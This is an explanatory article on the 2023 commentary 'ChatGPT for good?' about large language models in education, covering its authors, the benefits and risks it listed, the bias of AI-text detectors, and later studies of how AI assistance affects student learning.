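# The 2023 paper "ChatGPT for good?" on large language models in education, and Gjergji Kasneci's work on responsible data science

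## What is the paper, who wrote it, and what did it say language models could do for education?

*ChatGPT for Good?* (2023) is a commentary by Enkelejda Kasneci, Kathrin Seßler and 21 colleagues at three German universities. It discusses what large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, might do for learners and teachers, and lists twelve risks with remedies. The authors posted a first version in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, and the paper became one of the standard citations on AI in education. Its last author, Gjergji Kasneci, is a computer scientist who now holds the chair of Responsible Data Science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

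### From preprint to journal

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with an account could type in an essay question and get a fluent answer within seconds, roughly the kind of work schools had been setting as homework. Within weeks, New York City's education department had banned the program from its schools' devices and networks, as Kasneci and colleagues note. In Germany, TUM's press release for the paper, *ChatGPT kann zu mehr Bildungsgerechtigkeit führen* (2023), opens by describing great uncertainty in schools and universities since the program became public. Two days after the press release, Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU), Munich's other large university, held a public panel on how language models would change teaching and learning. Three of the paper's authors sat on the panel. MCML's announcement of the event, *Was verändert sich für uns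 durch ChatGPT?* (2023), says that many students and teachers did not know where this was heading.

The paper began as a preprint, a version that authors put online before a journal publishes it. It was posted on EdArXiv, an archive for education research, on 30 January 2023, according to TUM's English press release, *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education* (2023). The words "A Position Paper" appear above the title. The journal *Learning and Individual Differences* published the final version on 10 March, according to COSIMA, an LMU research group that contributed to it. The final version is article 102274 in volume 103, the April volume. In its abstract, "commentary" replaces "position paper". The paper presents no new data, and the authors ran no experiment and describe no systematic search of the literature.

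The two versions appeared less than six weeks apart, and their passages on benefits are nearly identical. The preprint has a longer survey of the models then available, while the journal version adds a warning about "many unknown unknowns" that only rigorous empirical research can clear up.

### What a language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Once it does that well, it can answer questions and write, because an answer is text that plausibly follows a question. The models in the paper share a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its central mechanism, self-attention, calculates how much each part of a text matters for the prediction, however far away that part is. This helps a program stay on the subject of an essay over several paragraphs.

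Training usually happens in two stages. In pre-training, the model is trained on a huge, general collection of text. Kasneci and colleagues write that GPT-3, the OpenAI model in many of the studies below, was trained on books, articles and websites and has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of data for a particular task. Someone who teaches contract law, for example, could fine-tune a general model on contracts. GPT-3 can also perform a task from a few examples in the request, or from none. Adapting an existing model is attractive to schools because they might manage it, whereas they will never have the text or the computers to train one from scratch.

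"ChatGPT for good?" uses the term "language model" broadly enough to include BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in words missing from sentences. BERT is useful for sorting and judging text, but not for conversation. The research the paper cites on language models in classrooms may therefore involve programs that have little in common with ChatGPT.

### Who wrote it

Thirteen of the 23 authors gave TUM as their university, nine gave LMU, and one, Gjergji Kasneci, gave Tübingen. The biggest group comes from computer science and mathematics: the two Kasnecis, Seßler, Eyke Hüllermeier and Stephan Günnemann (machine learning), Gitta Kutyniok (the mathematics of AI), Albrecht Schmidt (human-computer interaction), Stephan Krusche (software engineering), and Georg Groh and Daryna Dementieva (language processing). Frank Fischer, Tina Seidel, Michael Sailer, Matthias Stadler, Maria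 Bannert and Oleksandra Poquet work in education research and psychology. Four others specialise in how to teach a school subject: physics (Jochen Kuhn and Stefan Küchemann), the life sciences (Claudia Nerdel) and computing (Tilman Michaeli). Urs Gasser is a legal scholar, Jürgen Pfeffer a computational social scientist and Jochen Weller a cosmologist.

The authors come from an unusually wide range of disciplines for a paper on school technology. The journal's contribution statement credits only Enkelejda and Gjergji Kasneci with the conception, methodology and first draft, and the other 21 authors with reviewing and editing. The long author list is therefore better evidence that people from many disciplines read the text and put their names to it than that specialists in each discipline wrote their own part.

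"ChatGPT for good?" lists only the three universities as affiliations, not the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where both Kasnecis are now principal investigators. MCML, which published the announcement of the LMU panel, is one of six national AI competence centres in Germany. It brings together researchers from LMU, TUM and associated institutions, and has permanent funding from the German and Bavarian governments. According to TUM (2023), it had 45 principal investigators in May of that year.

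Some of the authors did belong to the centre at the time. The panel announcement of February 2023 lists Schmidt as one of the centre's investigators. A list of 32 journal papers from that year, MCML (2023), identifies Hüllermeier and Kutyniok as authors from the centre. *ChatGPT for good?* is not on the list, although both are among its authors. An older, undated roster, MCML's *Principal Investigators*, includes these three and Günnemann, so he may well have been a member in 2023 too. Neither Kasneci is on that roster.

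Both Kasnecis appear on a later roster, MCML's *Research Groups*, as core investigators alongside Günnemann, Hüllermeier and Schmidt. Kutyniok is no longer listed. MCML doesn't say when either Kasneci joined, but the earliest publications under their own names on its pages *Research Group Gjergji Kasneci* and *Research Group Enkelejda Kasneci* are from 2026, which suggests that they joined well after the paper. According to the University of Tübingen, Gjergji Kasneci left Tübingen for TUM in Munich on 1 April 2023, three weeks after the journal published the article.

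### What the authors hoped for

Kasneci and colleagues organise their proposals for learners mostly by age. Elementary school children could get grammar corrections, questions that prompt them to think about what they have read, and summaries of texts that are too hard for them. Middle and high school students could get practice problems, quizzes and step-by-step solutions in subjects including mathematics, physics and literature. University students could use a model to summarise and outline their reading, or to suggest unexplored aspects of a research topic. In group work, a model might structure a debate and give feedback during it. Remote learners could get exercises at the right level and work through them at their own pace.

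For people with visual impairments, "ChatGPT for good?" suggests combining a language model with speech-to-text or text-to-speech software. It also mentions using models to help learners with other disabilities write, translate and identify important passages. These suggestions come with the condition that speech therapists, educators and other specialists be available to adapt the technology to the particular disability. For professional training, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on legal, medical or IT texts so that it produces the language of the field. Trainees could then use it when learning to write technical reports, legal documents or medical records.

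"ChatGPT for good?" argues that language models could help teachers mainly by saving them time. A teacher could feed in the documents for a course and get back a syllabus with a short description of each topic. The model could also write questions at several levels of difficulty, so that everyone in a mixed-ability class can take part, and draft individual feedback on pupils' work. Language teachers could use it to explain grammar and give students conversation practice. The authors propose only to "semi-automate" grading, with the model highlighting likely strengths and weaknesses in an essay. They also expect models to help teachers check for plagiarism and keep up with new teaching methods. They write that these uses have "the potential to revolutionize teaching".

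Nearly every one of these sentences contains "can" or "could", and they have little support. The two sections that list the benefits contain one citation in total, to a magazine's collection of ChatGPT blunders. The paper also contains an unresolved contradiction. Personalised learning comes first in its list of benefits for teachers, but its later list of risks includes a "lack of adaptability", meaning that the models cannot adjust to what different students and teachers need, and may fall short of the personalisation that effective learning requires. Perhaps the first passage is about models that teachers and developers have done some work on, and the second is about the unmodified models of January 2023. The authors do expect adaptability to improve, but they don't explain how the two passages fit together.

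### The evidence in early 2023

"ChatGPT for good?" reviews studies since 2018 in a separate chapter. Most of them concern what the models could produce. Dijkstra and colleagues used GPT-3 to write multiple-choice questions, with answers, for a reading comprehension task. They argued that this spares teachers from designing quizzes and gives students a way to test themselves before an exam. Bhat and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the materials of a data science course and used it to generate assessment questions. A second GPT-3 model and human experts evaluated the questions, and the experts rated them favourably. Sarsa and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's model for computer code, to generate programming exercises with correct solutions, automatic tests and explanations. Other groups generated mathematics word problems and the wrong options for multiple-choice tests.

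These results about output are useful, because a teacher saves some minutes if a machine can write a good question in a second. But an expert's favourable rating of a GPT-3 quiz can't establish whether students learn more from it than from the one in the textbook.

"ChatGPT for good?" cites work by Bernius, Krusche and Bruegge, who used language processing to generate comments on students' written answers in large courses and cut grading effort by up to 85%. Kasneci and colleagues report that the comments were highly precise and that students thought the quality had improved. The saving matters because teachers run out of time to give feedback in courses with hundreds of students. But 85% is the best case and measures graders' effort, and the reported improvement is in students' opinion of the feedback. Krusche is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is partly a self-citation, which is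 common in a commentary.

Michael Sailer, another of the 23, led the study with the strongest design for testing learning. In this experiment, trainee teachers practised diagnosing pupils' learning difficulties. Some received feedback that a language-processing system adapted to what they had written, and others received static feedback. Those who received adaptive feedback justified their diagnoses better. Unlike the studies discussed so far, this one measured people's performance. But a well-argued diagnosis is not necessarily correct, and the experiment did not compare adaptive feedback with a human instructor's comments. In a study by Zhu and colleagues of a high school task on climate, automated scoring and feedback also helped students revise their scientific arguments.

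Neither Bernius nor Sailer tested a chatbot like ChatGPT. The paper describes the systems they tested as "NLP-based", and natural language processing (NLP) is the whole field of handling human language by computer. Their studies are therefore decent evidence that quick, individual feedback is useful, but weaker evidence that a general-purpose chatbot would provide it.

The findings on feedback are more tentative for GPT-3 itself, and "ChatGPT for good?" is not always a reliable guide to them. It says Moore and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to evaluate answers written by chemistry students. But the title of the cited work refers to short answer *questions* written by students, and evaluating those is a different task.

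The review went online in January 2023, when ChatGPT was still new, and only one of the studies it covered tested the model. Kung and colleagues gave ChatGPT the United States Medical Licensing Exam, and it scored at or near the passing threshold without any medical fine-tuning. They took this as a sign that such models could assist medical education. The study showed that ChatGPT had a good deal of medical knowledge, but it involved no students.

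The authors found so little about teachers and language models that they began with surveys of teachers on AI in general. Teachers in a European pilot study were keen on AI but had few AI-related skills. In South Korea, teachers who believe that students construct their own knowledge were more likely to adopt AI tools than teachers who see their job as passing knowledge on. Such surveys can predict who will try a tool, but they don't measure whether it works. A 2021 review of educational chatbots, which the authors also cite, had found few empirical studies of effective ways to teach with them.

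Kasneci and colleagues report some effects on learners while they were using the software. Children asked more curious questions when GPT-3 supplied the cues, and language students got better support from a chatbot that followed a mind map than from a conventional one. The most important gap in the evidence for the hopes Kasneci and colleagues express is that they report nothing on what learners could still do weeks later without the tool.

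Tack and Piech came closest to testing the machine tutor that many of the proposals assume. In 2022 they examined how two conversational models, GPT-3 and Blender, reply to a student in an educational dialogue. Both models could answer adequately and seemed to understand the learner, Blender especially, but they were "well behind human performance" at helping the student. A student who feels understood has little reason to notice that a tutor's help is poor. "ChatGPT for good?" concludes from the literature that language models "can only serve as assistive tools" and cannot replace the teacher.

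## What risks did the paper see, and what did it mean by responsible use?

The paper's chapter on risks describes twelve challenges. For eleven of them, it lists what the authors call mitigation strategies, 57 in total. Kasneci and colleagues never define responsible use, but they come close in their closing remarks, which say that schools should meet strict privacy, security, environmental, regulatory and ethical requirements, and that people should keep monitoring and guiding what the models do. Most of the lists of strategies also include some form of this human oversight.

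### Harm to learning

The authors worry that learners will stop thinking for themselves. A model gives students answers without any effort from them, which could "amplify laziness" and weaken the habit of investigating a question. They suggest that students use the model to generate hypotheses or explore other points of view, check its claims against books and articles, and experiment with it until they know where it fails.

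Teachers can also become too reliant on a model. The remedies for this are vaguer. The first is to use language models "only as a complementary supplement", which restates the aim without explaining how to reach it. Others include training, monitoring and incentives for schools to develop good teaching strategies.

Fluent writing makes both problems worse, because a confident, grammatical paragraph gives a student no hint that it contains a false claim. This is the only challenge for which the authors don't list separate remedies. They refer back to their remedies for verification and add that schools should teach students how to investigate and corroborate what they read. They treat the effort of verification as a separate challenge, because it requires consulting reliable sources, having experts review the output, and regularly updating the model.

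### Expertise, money and access

Many teachers and schools don't know how to fit a language model into their teaching. Kasneci and colleagues recommend training, open tutorials, communities where teachers share experience, and new educational theory. They also expect maintenance costs to burden schools with small budgets, so they suggest open pre-trained models, shared cloud computing, and saving the model for the most valuable tasks. For energy use, they recommend efficient hardware and renewable power. The entry on energy also covers lawful data collection and bias, so the twelve challenges overlap considerably.

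A short chapter after the twelve challenges covers access and interfaces. Most research on language models focuses on English, so speakers of other languages may get less from them, and some schools can't afford what others can. The authors write that governments may need to regulate access, because without fairness the technology "may seriously widen the education gap like no other technology before it".

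"ChatGPT for good?" recommends interfaces that suit the user's age, maturity and motor skills. For children, it suggests games and hiding the text's "machinery artifacts", while older learners could practise fact-checking on visibly machine-made content. Hiding artifacts is harmless if the word means glitches, but if it means signs that a machine wrote the text, younger pupils would get the fewest warnings even though they are the least able to spot false claims.

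### Copyright, privacy and bias

A model can reproduce a sentence or a whole paragraph from its training text, which creates copyright and plagiarism problems. Kasneci and colleagues want developers to ask authors for permission, follow the licences of open content and set clear terms for generated text. They also worry about data breaches and about companies using pupils' data for purposes other than education. Their privacy remedies include consent before any data collection, encryption, regular audits and a plan for responding to breaches. This list is more concrete than the paper's others, perhaps because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already set out much of it.

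The paper's explanation of bias starts with the training data, because whatever is common in that text has the most influence on a model's output. Knowledge about a small ethnic group can "fade into the background" if the text contains little about that group. The model can also repeat, and even amplify, prejudice in the text.

The authors propose six remedies:

- diverse data for training and fine-tuning
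- regular tests of how the model performs for different groups
- fairness measures and technical corrections, applied to the data beforehand or to the output afterwards
- transparency about the output and the data and assumptions behind it
- training for educators in recognising bias
- continuous updates with "diverse, unbiased data", under the supervision of human experts

A school that uses a company's chatbot can do little about most of these, because only the company can change the training data or the model. The last remedy also assumes that somebody can supply unbiased data, when the lack of it is the problem.

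Diverse data can itself cause distortion, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*. They trained versions of the language model BERT to score eighth-graders' answers in a Californian science test as 0, 1 or 2 points. They trained one version on a realistic mix of answers, with English learners in the minority, and another on equal numbers of answers by English learners and other pupils.

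For questions with only about 200 answers from English learners, human graders scored those pupils a median of 0.49 points below the others. The gap was 0.47 points for the model with the realistic mix and 0.37 for the balanced model. Balancing the data therefore shrank the gap by about a quarter, although the pupils' answers were the same. Both models were about 76% accurate, so a school that checked only accuracy would have missed the change. With 1,000 or more answers from English learners, the researchers found no significant distortion. They took the human scores as the standard, but if the graders had been too harsh on English learners, the balanced model may have accidentally corrected some of that.

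Kasneci and colleagues also say that biased output can introduce students early to the biases of their society and the risks of AI, if the teacher handles it sensibly. For example, a class could ask a model for stories about a nurse and an engineer and count how often each is a woman. This is a good idea for bias that students can see, but a scoring model's bias may only show up across hundreds of answers. The lesson also needs a teacher who can recognise bias, and they warn in the same paper that many teachers lack expertise.

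### Detectors and perplexity

Teachers find it increasingly hard to tell whether a student or a machine wrote a text. Kasneci and colleagues expected "additional support" from detectors such as GPTZero, which was then new. They also mentioned watermarking, where the provider steers a model towards word combinations that people rarely use. For the long run, they put more hope in curricula that require creative use of the models.

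They note that GPTZero uses perplexity, which they describe rather loosely as a hint at the writer's "generalization capabilities". Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(word | preceding words))

Here N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. The perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of one half, and 50 if every word has a probability of one in fifty. In a ten-word sentence, replacing one word with another that is a hundred times less likely raises the perplexity by 58%, if the other probabilities stay the same.

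Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity, but so does plain human writing. James Zou, who co-wrote the best-known study of the problem, told Education Week (2023) that English learners may rely more on common words while they build their vocabulary, and that detectors are therefore more likely to flag their writing.

In that study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, on human-written essays. They used 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

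The samples were small, and the two groups of writers differed in more than their native language. A second experiment addresses part of this objection. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the average rate at which detectors flagged them fell from 61% to 12%. The detectors were therefore more likely to flag a student who had written without help than one whose text ChatGPT had polished. The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the rate rose to 57%. This result is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays.

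### What later tests of detectors found

The best commercial detectors now raise far fewer false alarms. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found error rates near zero for the commercial detector Pangram, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, partly on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT's release. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these passages and Originality.ai flagged 3.8%. In November 2026, GPTZero published results for its latest version, with no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays or on 914 essays by English learners in American schools. These are the vendor's own figures. The 914 essays are the better evidence because the company kept them out of its training data, whereas the TOEFL essays had been public for more than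 three years.

Other detectors still make many mistakes. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 publicly available systems on 41,743 essays by American students. Most were more likely to flag English learners, but the effect was usually small, and more accurate detectors tended to be less biased. Seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White English learners. Three human experts performed at about chance level on the same task, so a teacher's judgment is a poor check on a detector.

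The risk of wrongly flagging human writing as AI-generated depends on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after professional editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. All four detectors that relied on simple word-probability statistics, a family that includes perplexity, flagged nearly everything. The study used every detector at its standard settings and had no comparison group of native speakers, so it shows unreliability more clearly than bias against non-native speakers.

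In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) argues that trained detectors also depend mainly on how predictable a text is. In his tests, the writers at greatest risk were native speakers with a polished, formal style. Correcting the grammar of non-native essays raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale. This is compatible with Liang's finding that polishing helps, because richer vocabulary makes a text less predictable, while correct grammar makes it more predictable.

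None of the methods Smirnov tried removed the bias against formal prose without making the detector worse at catching text from models it wasn't trained on. Some only shifted the false alarms to other writers. His argument also exposes a gap in the 2023 paper's account of bias. More diverse training data can't fully remove this bias if the detector relies mainly on predictability, because some people write predictably. The best commercial tools have low error rates, which suggests that the problem is less severe in practice, at least while companies keep updating the tools.

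Text that a student wrote and an AI then corrected is now harder to judge. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after a light AI edit, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags were partly justified, since an AI had worked on the text. But Kasneci and colleagues recommend language models for this kind of correction, so a pupil who follows their advice could be accused of cheating.

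Schools also have to decide what counts as a positive result. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of college applications, found that both tools had low false-positive rates for the "AI" label. GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

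### Tensions in the argument

The paper first recommends language models for checking plagiarism and later warns that machine-written text is hard to recognise. The two passages are compatible because these are different tasks. A plagiarism checker finds a source that a teacher can look up, so it won't catch a newly generated essay, which has no source to find. A detector of machine-written text gives only a probability, and as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, nobody can check its verdict against evidence in the same way.

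The contradiction over personalisation is harder to resolve. "ChatGPT for good?" proposes to remedy the models' lack of adaptability by adjusting their output using data on each student's prior knowledge, performance and "learning style". Schools would then have to collect more of the sensitive data that the paper's privacy section recommends protecting.

In the theory of learning styles, a "visual" learner, for example, does better with pictures and an "auditory" learner with speech. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation from matching lessons to styles. But the theory predicts that each type of learner does best with their own kind of lesson, and only 26% of the outcome measures showed this for at least two styles. Most of the studies were also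 of low quality, and the researchers concluded that the benefits were too small and infrequent to justify widespread use. Hattie and O'Leary drew on 17 meta-analyses and put the effect at 0.04 standard deviations, according to the abstract in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). The mistake does limited damage to *ChatGPT for good?*, because learning style is only one example in a parenthesis and prior knowledge is a much better basis for adapting lessons.

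Human oversight takes time, and saving teachers' time is one of the main benefits the paper promises. A teacher who has to validate every explanation and check every grade for bias may save very little. "ChatGPT for good?" doesn't estimate how much time teachers would still save.

The remedies are also unranked, so a school that can afford only one or two gets no help in choosing. Many are not assigned to anyone. "Regular monitoring and evaluation of the model's performance", for example, could fall to OpenAI, a ministry or a teacher. The TUM interview *Position paper on ChatGPT outlines opportunities for schools and universities* (2023) is clearer about who is responsible, saying that providers must take data protection, bias and transparency very seriously.

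"ChatGPT for good?" was a quick commentary, and it says only that its remedies "could serve as a starting point". It therefore had good reason not to rank them, but less reason to leave out who should act, since it was already clear in January 2023 that a teacher couldn't change ChatGPT's training data.

### The verdict that the risks are "manageable"

Kasneci and colleagues say they believe that, "despite many difficulties and challenges", the risks are "manageable" and "should be addressed". They acknowledge that the commentary reflects their optimism. They also argue that bias, misuse and the need for oversight come with every transformative digital technology.

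But the chapter on risks cites no classroom trial of any of its remedies and doesn't estimate their cost. The paper's verdict rests mainly on the authors' judgement that training, oversight and further research would be enough, and it depends on providers, governments and schools carrying these out.

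## How was the paper received, and what has later evidence shown?

"ChatGPT for good?" received press coverage before it appeared in a journal. Eight days after the preprint went online, TUM published an interview with Enkelejda Kasneci, who had coordinated the paper. She called New York City's ban on ChatGPT "the wrong way" and "the easy way out". She argued that ChatGPT could make education more equitable because it lets anyone with internet access learn, regardless of the quality of their country's schools. She said it could also help people who struggle to express themselves in writing, for example because of a disability. The worries about homework reminded her of the debates when Wikipedia appeared, and she added that we learn something about an exam if a program can write the answers to it.

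The interview is more hopeful than the paper, which had warned that the technology might seriously widen the education gap. Kasneci said that researchers still had to deliver more robust conclusions about the effects on learning. When asked what teachers should do in the meantime, she told them to "try out these tools" with their students and with a critical eye. The advice is reasonable for a teacher who wants to know what pupils are already using at home, but it put classroom use ahead of the evidence she had just asked for.

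### What the citations show

Researchers soon began citing the paper routinely. *Generative AI in Education* (2025), a study that counts and maps publications, covers 3,808 research articles indexed in Scopus as of 4 May 2025. Its co-citation map, which links works cited by the same article, includes only the 49 works that had at least 40 citations. "ChatGPT for good?" is one of them, so at least 40 of the articles cited it, and the actual number is probably much higher.

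Alsulami, Dajam and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a second index, Web of Science. In *From Early Growth to Conceptual Formation*, they mapped 959 open-access articles on higher education and named "ChatGPT for good?" as one of four prominent examples in their co-citation network.

Neither study gives a rank for "ChatGPT for good?", and it isn't among the most cited articles they discuss. The top article is by Dwivedi and colleagues in the first study, with 2,111 citations, and by Cotton and colleagues in the second, with 597. The paper's absence is weak evidence about how often people cite it, because each ranking covers only articles in that study's sample. The first sample left out editorials and reviews, which may have ruled out a commentary, and the second left out everything that wasn't open access.

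Its timing certainly helped it gather citations. According to *Topics and Trends of Using ChatGPT in Education* (2026), which covers 2,798 documents, those from 2023 are the most cited, although three times as many came out in 2024. An early paper has more time to collect citations and few competitors in its first months. *Artificial Intelligence for Assessment and Feedback in Medical Education* gives the same caution about citation figures in its own field.

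Researchers can cite a paper without agreeing with it, and a paper on opportunities and challenges is easy to cite in the introduction to almost any article on the subject. Citations in this field haven't been much of a guide to evidence either. Bernstein, Ramsamooj and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and Categorization of the Top 100 Articles*, classified the 100 most cited papers on language models as of March 2024. Half were opinion pieces, narrative reviews or theoretical papers, and only one was an interventional study, in which researchers change something and measure what happens.

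### The sceptics

The sceptics Neil Selwyn and Alexandra Sinclair wrote about the general enthusiasm for AI in education rather than this paper, but some of what they say also applies to the paper.

Selwyn (2024), in *On the Limits of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Education*, raises four objections. Two, harm to minority students and harm to the environment, overlap with the challenges that Kasneci and colleagues list. Another is that data can't capture what goes on in a classroom. Selwyn's example is a Princeton project in which expert teams had nearly 13,000 data points per child, from more than 4,000 families, and still couldn't predict school grades and other outcomes even moderately well. The analogy is loose, because a tutor needs to work out what a pupil misunderstood this afternoon, which is much easier than predicting how the pupil's life will go.

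His remaining objection is a bigger problem for the 2023 paper. He argues that schools change to suit the software, with pupils writing in ways that a machine can process and teachers choosing methods that produce usable data. Better training data, audits and human oversight address a system's mistakes, but they don't address this objection, because a system that worked well would give schools even more reason to adapt to it.

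In a 2023 post on a London School of Economics blog, Alexandra Sinclair borrows Selwyn's term "technological pessimism", which means asking what drawbacks come with an improvement. She wants students to learn how ChatGPT works, where it fails and who profits from exaggerating its abilities. Kasneci and colleagues would agree with most of that. Sinclair also argues that the models are mimics with no capacity for abstract reasoning, citing one that suggested churros as an alternative to surgical tools. Later models have made this part of her argument outdated, but their greater accuracy also makes students more tempted to use them for homework.

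### Less effort, weaker reasoning

In April and May 2023, within weeks of the journal publication, three of the paper's 23 authors, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, tested a concern close to the one the paper raised about effortless answers. In their study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (2024), they asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictitious friend on whether sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles is safe. They randomly assigned 44 students to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 47 to Google. The students had 20 minutes for research and then wrote a recommendation without notes.

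The researchers thought an easier search might leave students with more capacity to understand the content, or might lead them to process it less. The results favour the second theory. Students rated their mental effort on scales from 1 to 7, and the ChatGPT group reported less of every kind than the Google group. The biggest gap was in the effort of making sense of the material, at 3.14 against 4.79. The ChatGPT group even found the topic simpler, though both groups studied the same one. The ChatGPT group's justifications scored 1.20 on average, against 1.87 for the Google group, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

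Both scores are low, since the maximum was 7. The score also depended on which points students mentioned, so students who read a single answer were always likely to do worse than those who visited several websites. The researchers had expected ChatGPT to make the recommendations more alike, but it didn't. The experiment is good evidence that students thought less about this question with ChatGPT than with a search engine. It involved one task and no later test, so it can't establish a lasting effect on students' habits.

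### What happens when the AI is gone

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with their usual materials, a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not the answer. They all then took an exam without AI.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, which had no AI, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group. The tutor withheld answers, but it was also more accurate than the chatbot because teachers had helped add correct solutions and common mistakes to its instructions. It's unclear from the trial how much each difference mattered. The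 results do show that safeguards can remove most of the harm, but the tutor group's higher practice scores led to no measurable improvement in the exam.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether using AI also makes people give up sooner. They recruited paid participants in the United States through the research platform Prolific. In the first experiment, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive one. The sidebar was then removed without warning for three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group, which had worked without AI throughout, solved 73% and skipped 11%.

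That comparison has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But the AI group had GPT-5's help on those problems, so the rule removed only 3% of that group, compared with 25% of the control group. That left more of the weaker participants in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing people on basic fractions before anyone had access to AI. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The gap had shrunk from 16 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference was not significant. The fractions experiments therefore provide decent evidence of worse performance but rather weak evidence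 of reduced persistence, the effect named first in the title. Liu and colleagues report that a third experiment, with 201 recruits and reading comprehension questions, supports the same pattern.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal in the second experiment:

| Use of AI during practice | Participants | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
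| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had access but didn't use it | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no access | 277 | 77% |

These groups had similar scores beforehand, but the participants chose how to use the AI. Someone who ignores a button that gives the answer is probably more motivated than average, which would explain at least part of the 89%. Participants also had little reason to try, because the payment was fixed and wrong answers carried no penalty. A student with an exam next week might behave differently. Still, the table fits Bastani's result, in which the harm came from a chatbot that gave answers and largely disappeared with one that gave hints.

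### Weeks later

The 2023 paper's review lacked evidence on what learners can still do weeks after using a model, but a little now exists. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates given unrestricted access to ChatGPT while they studied did substantially worse on assessments weeks later. It also summarises a study by Kreijkes and colleagues, in which secondary school students who relied on AI-generated notes found the task easier and remembered less than those who wrote their own.

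Choudhuri and colleagues examined whether such effects become habits. They surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, their routine use of it and how they approach coursework. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking. A survey at one point in time can't show which came first, and students who don't enjoy thinking hard have a reason to use AI more. All the measures were self-reported.

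The 2023 paper proposes letting students experiment with a model as one remedy. In this survey, students with experience of generative AI were no less prone to disengage, and those who were confident with computers and keen on technology were more prone to it. This doesn't refute the remedy, because unsupervised experience differs from a lesson on a model's errors, but it does suggest that familiarity alone isn't enough.

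### Trials with gains, and a dispute about averages

Some trials have found that students learn more with a language model. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) studied four high school classes learning English as a second language. They randomly assigned some students to interactive GPT-4 sessions in place of ordinary homework. Those students improved more in grammar and were more engaged. GPT-4 was instructed to lead them through an exercise with feedback and follow-up questions, so they still had to do the work. The trial was small, and it compared GPT-4 with homework that offers no immediate response. But most schools face that same choice, since few can provide every student with a human tutor at home.

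Deng and colleagues make much larger claims in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. It covered 69 experimental studies from 2022 to 2024, according to *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a summary published by the University of Maine at Presque Isle. On average, students who used ChatGPT performed better, felt more motivated and were more inclined towards higher-order thinking. They also used less mental effort.

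In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues use this meta-analysis as their example of what is wrong with the field. Their objection comes from an old debate in education research about whether a medium, such as television or a computer, can itself cause learning, or whether only the teaching method can. Suppose one class gets ChatGPT along with new exercises and instant feedback, and another gets the usual lecture. If the first class does better, the exercises or the feedback may be the reason, and a teacher could perhaps have provided both without ChatGPT. Weidlich and colleagues argue that this kind of confusion may leave the measured effects "uninterpretable". Averaging 69 such comparisons gives a more precise number but doesn't show what caused the effect.

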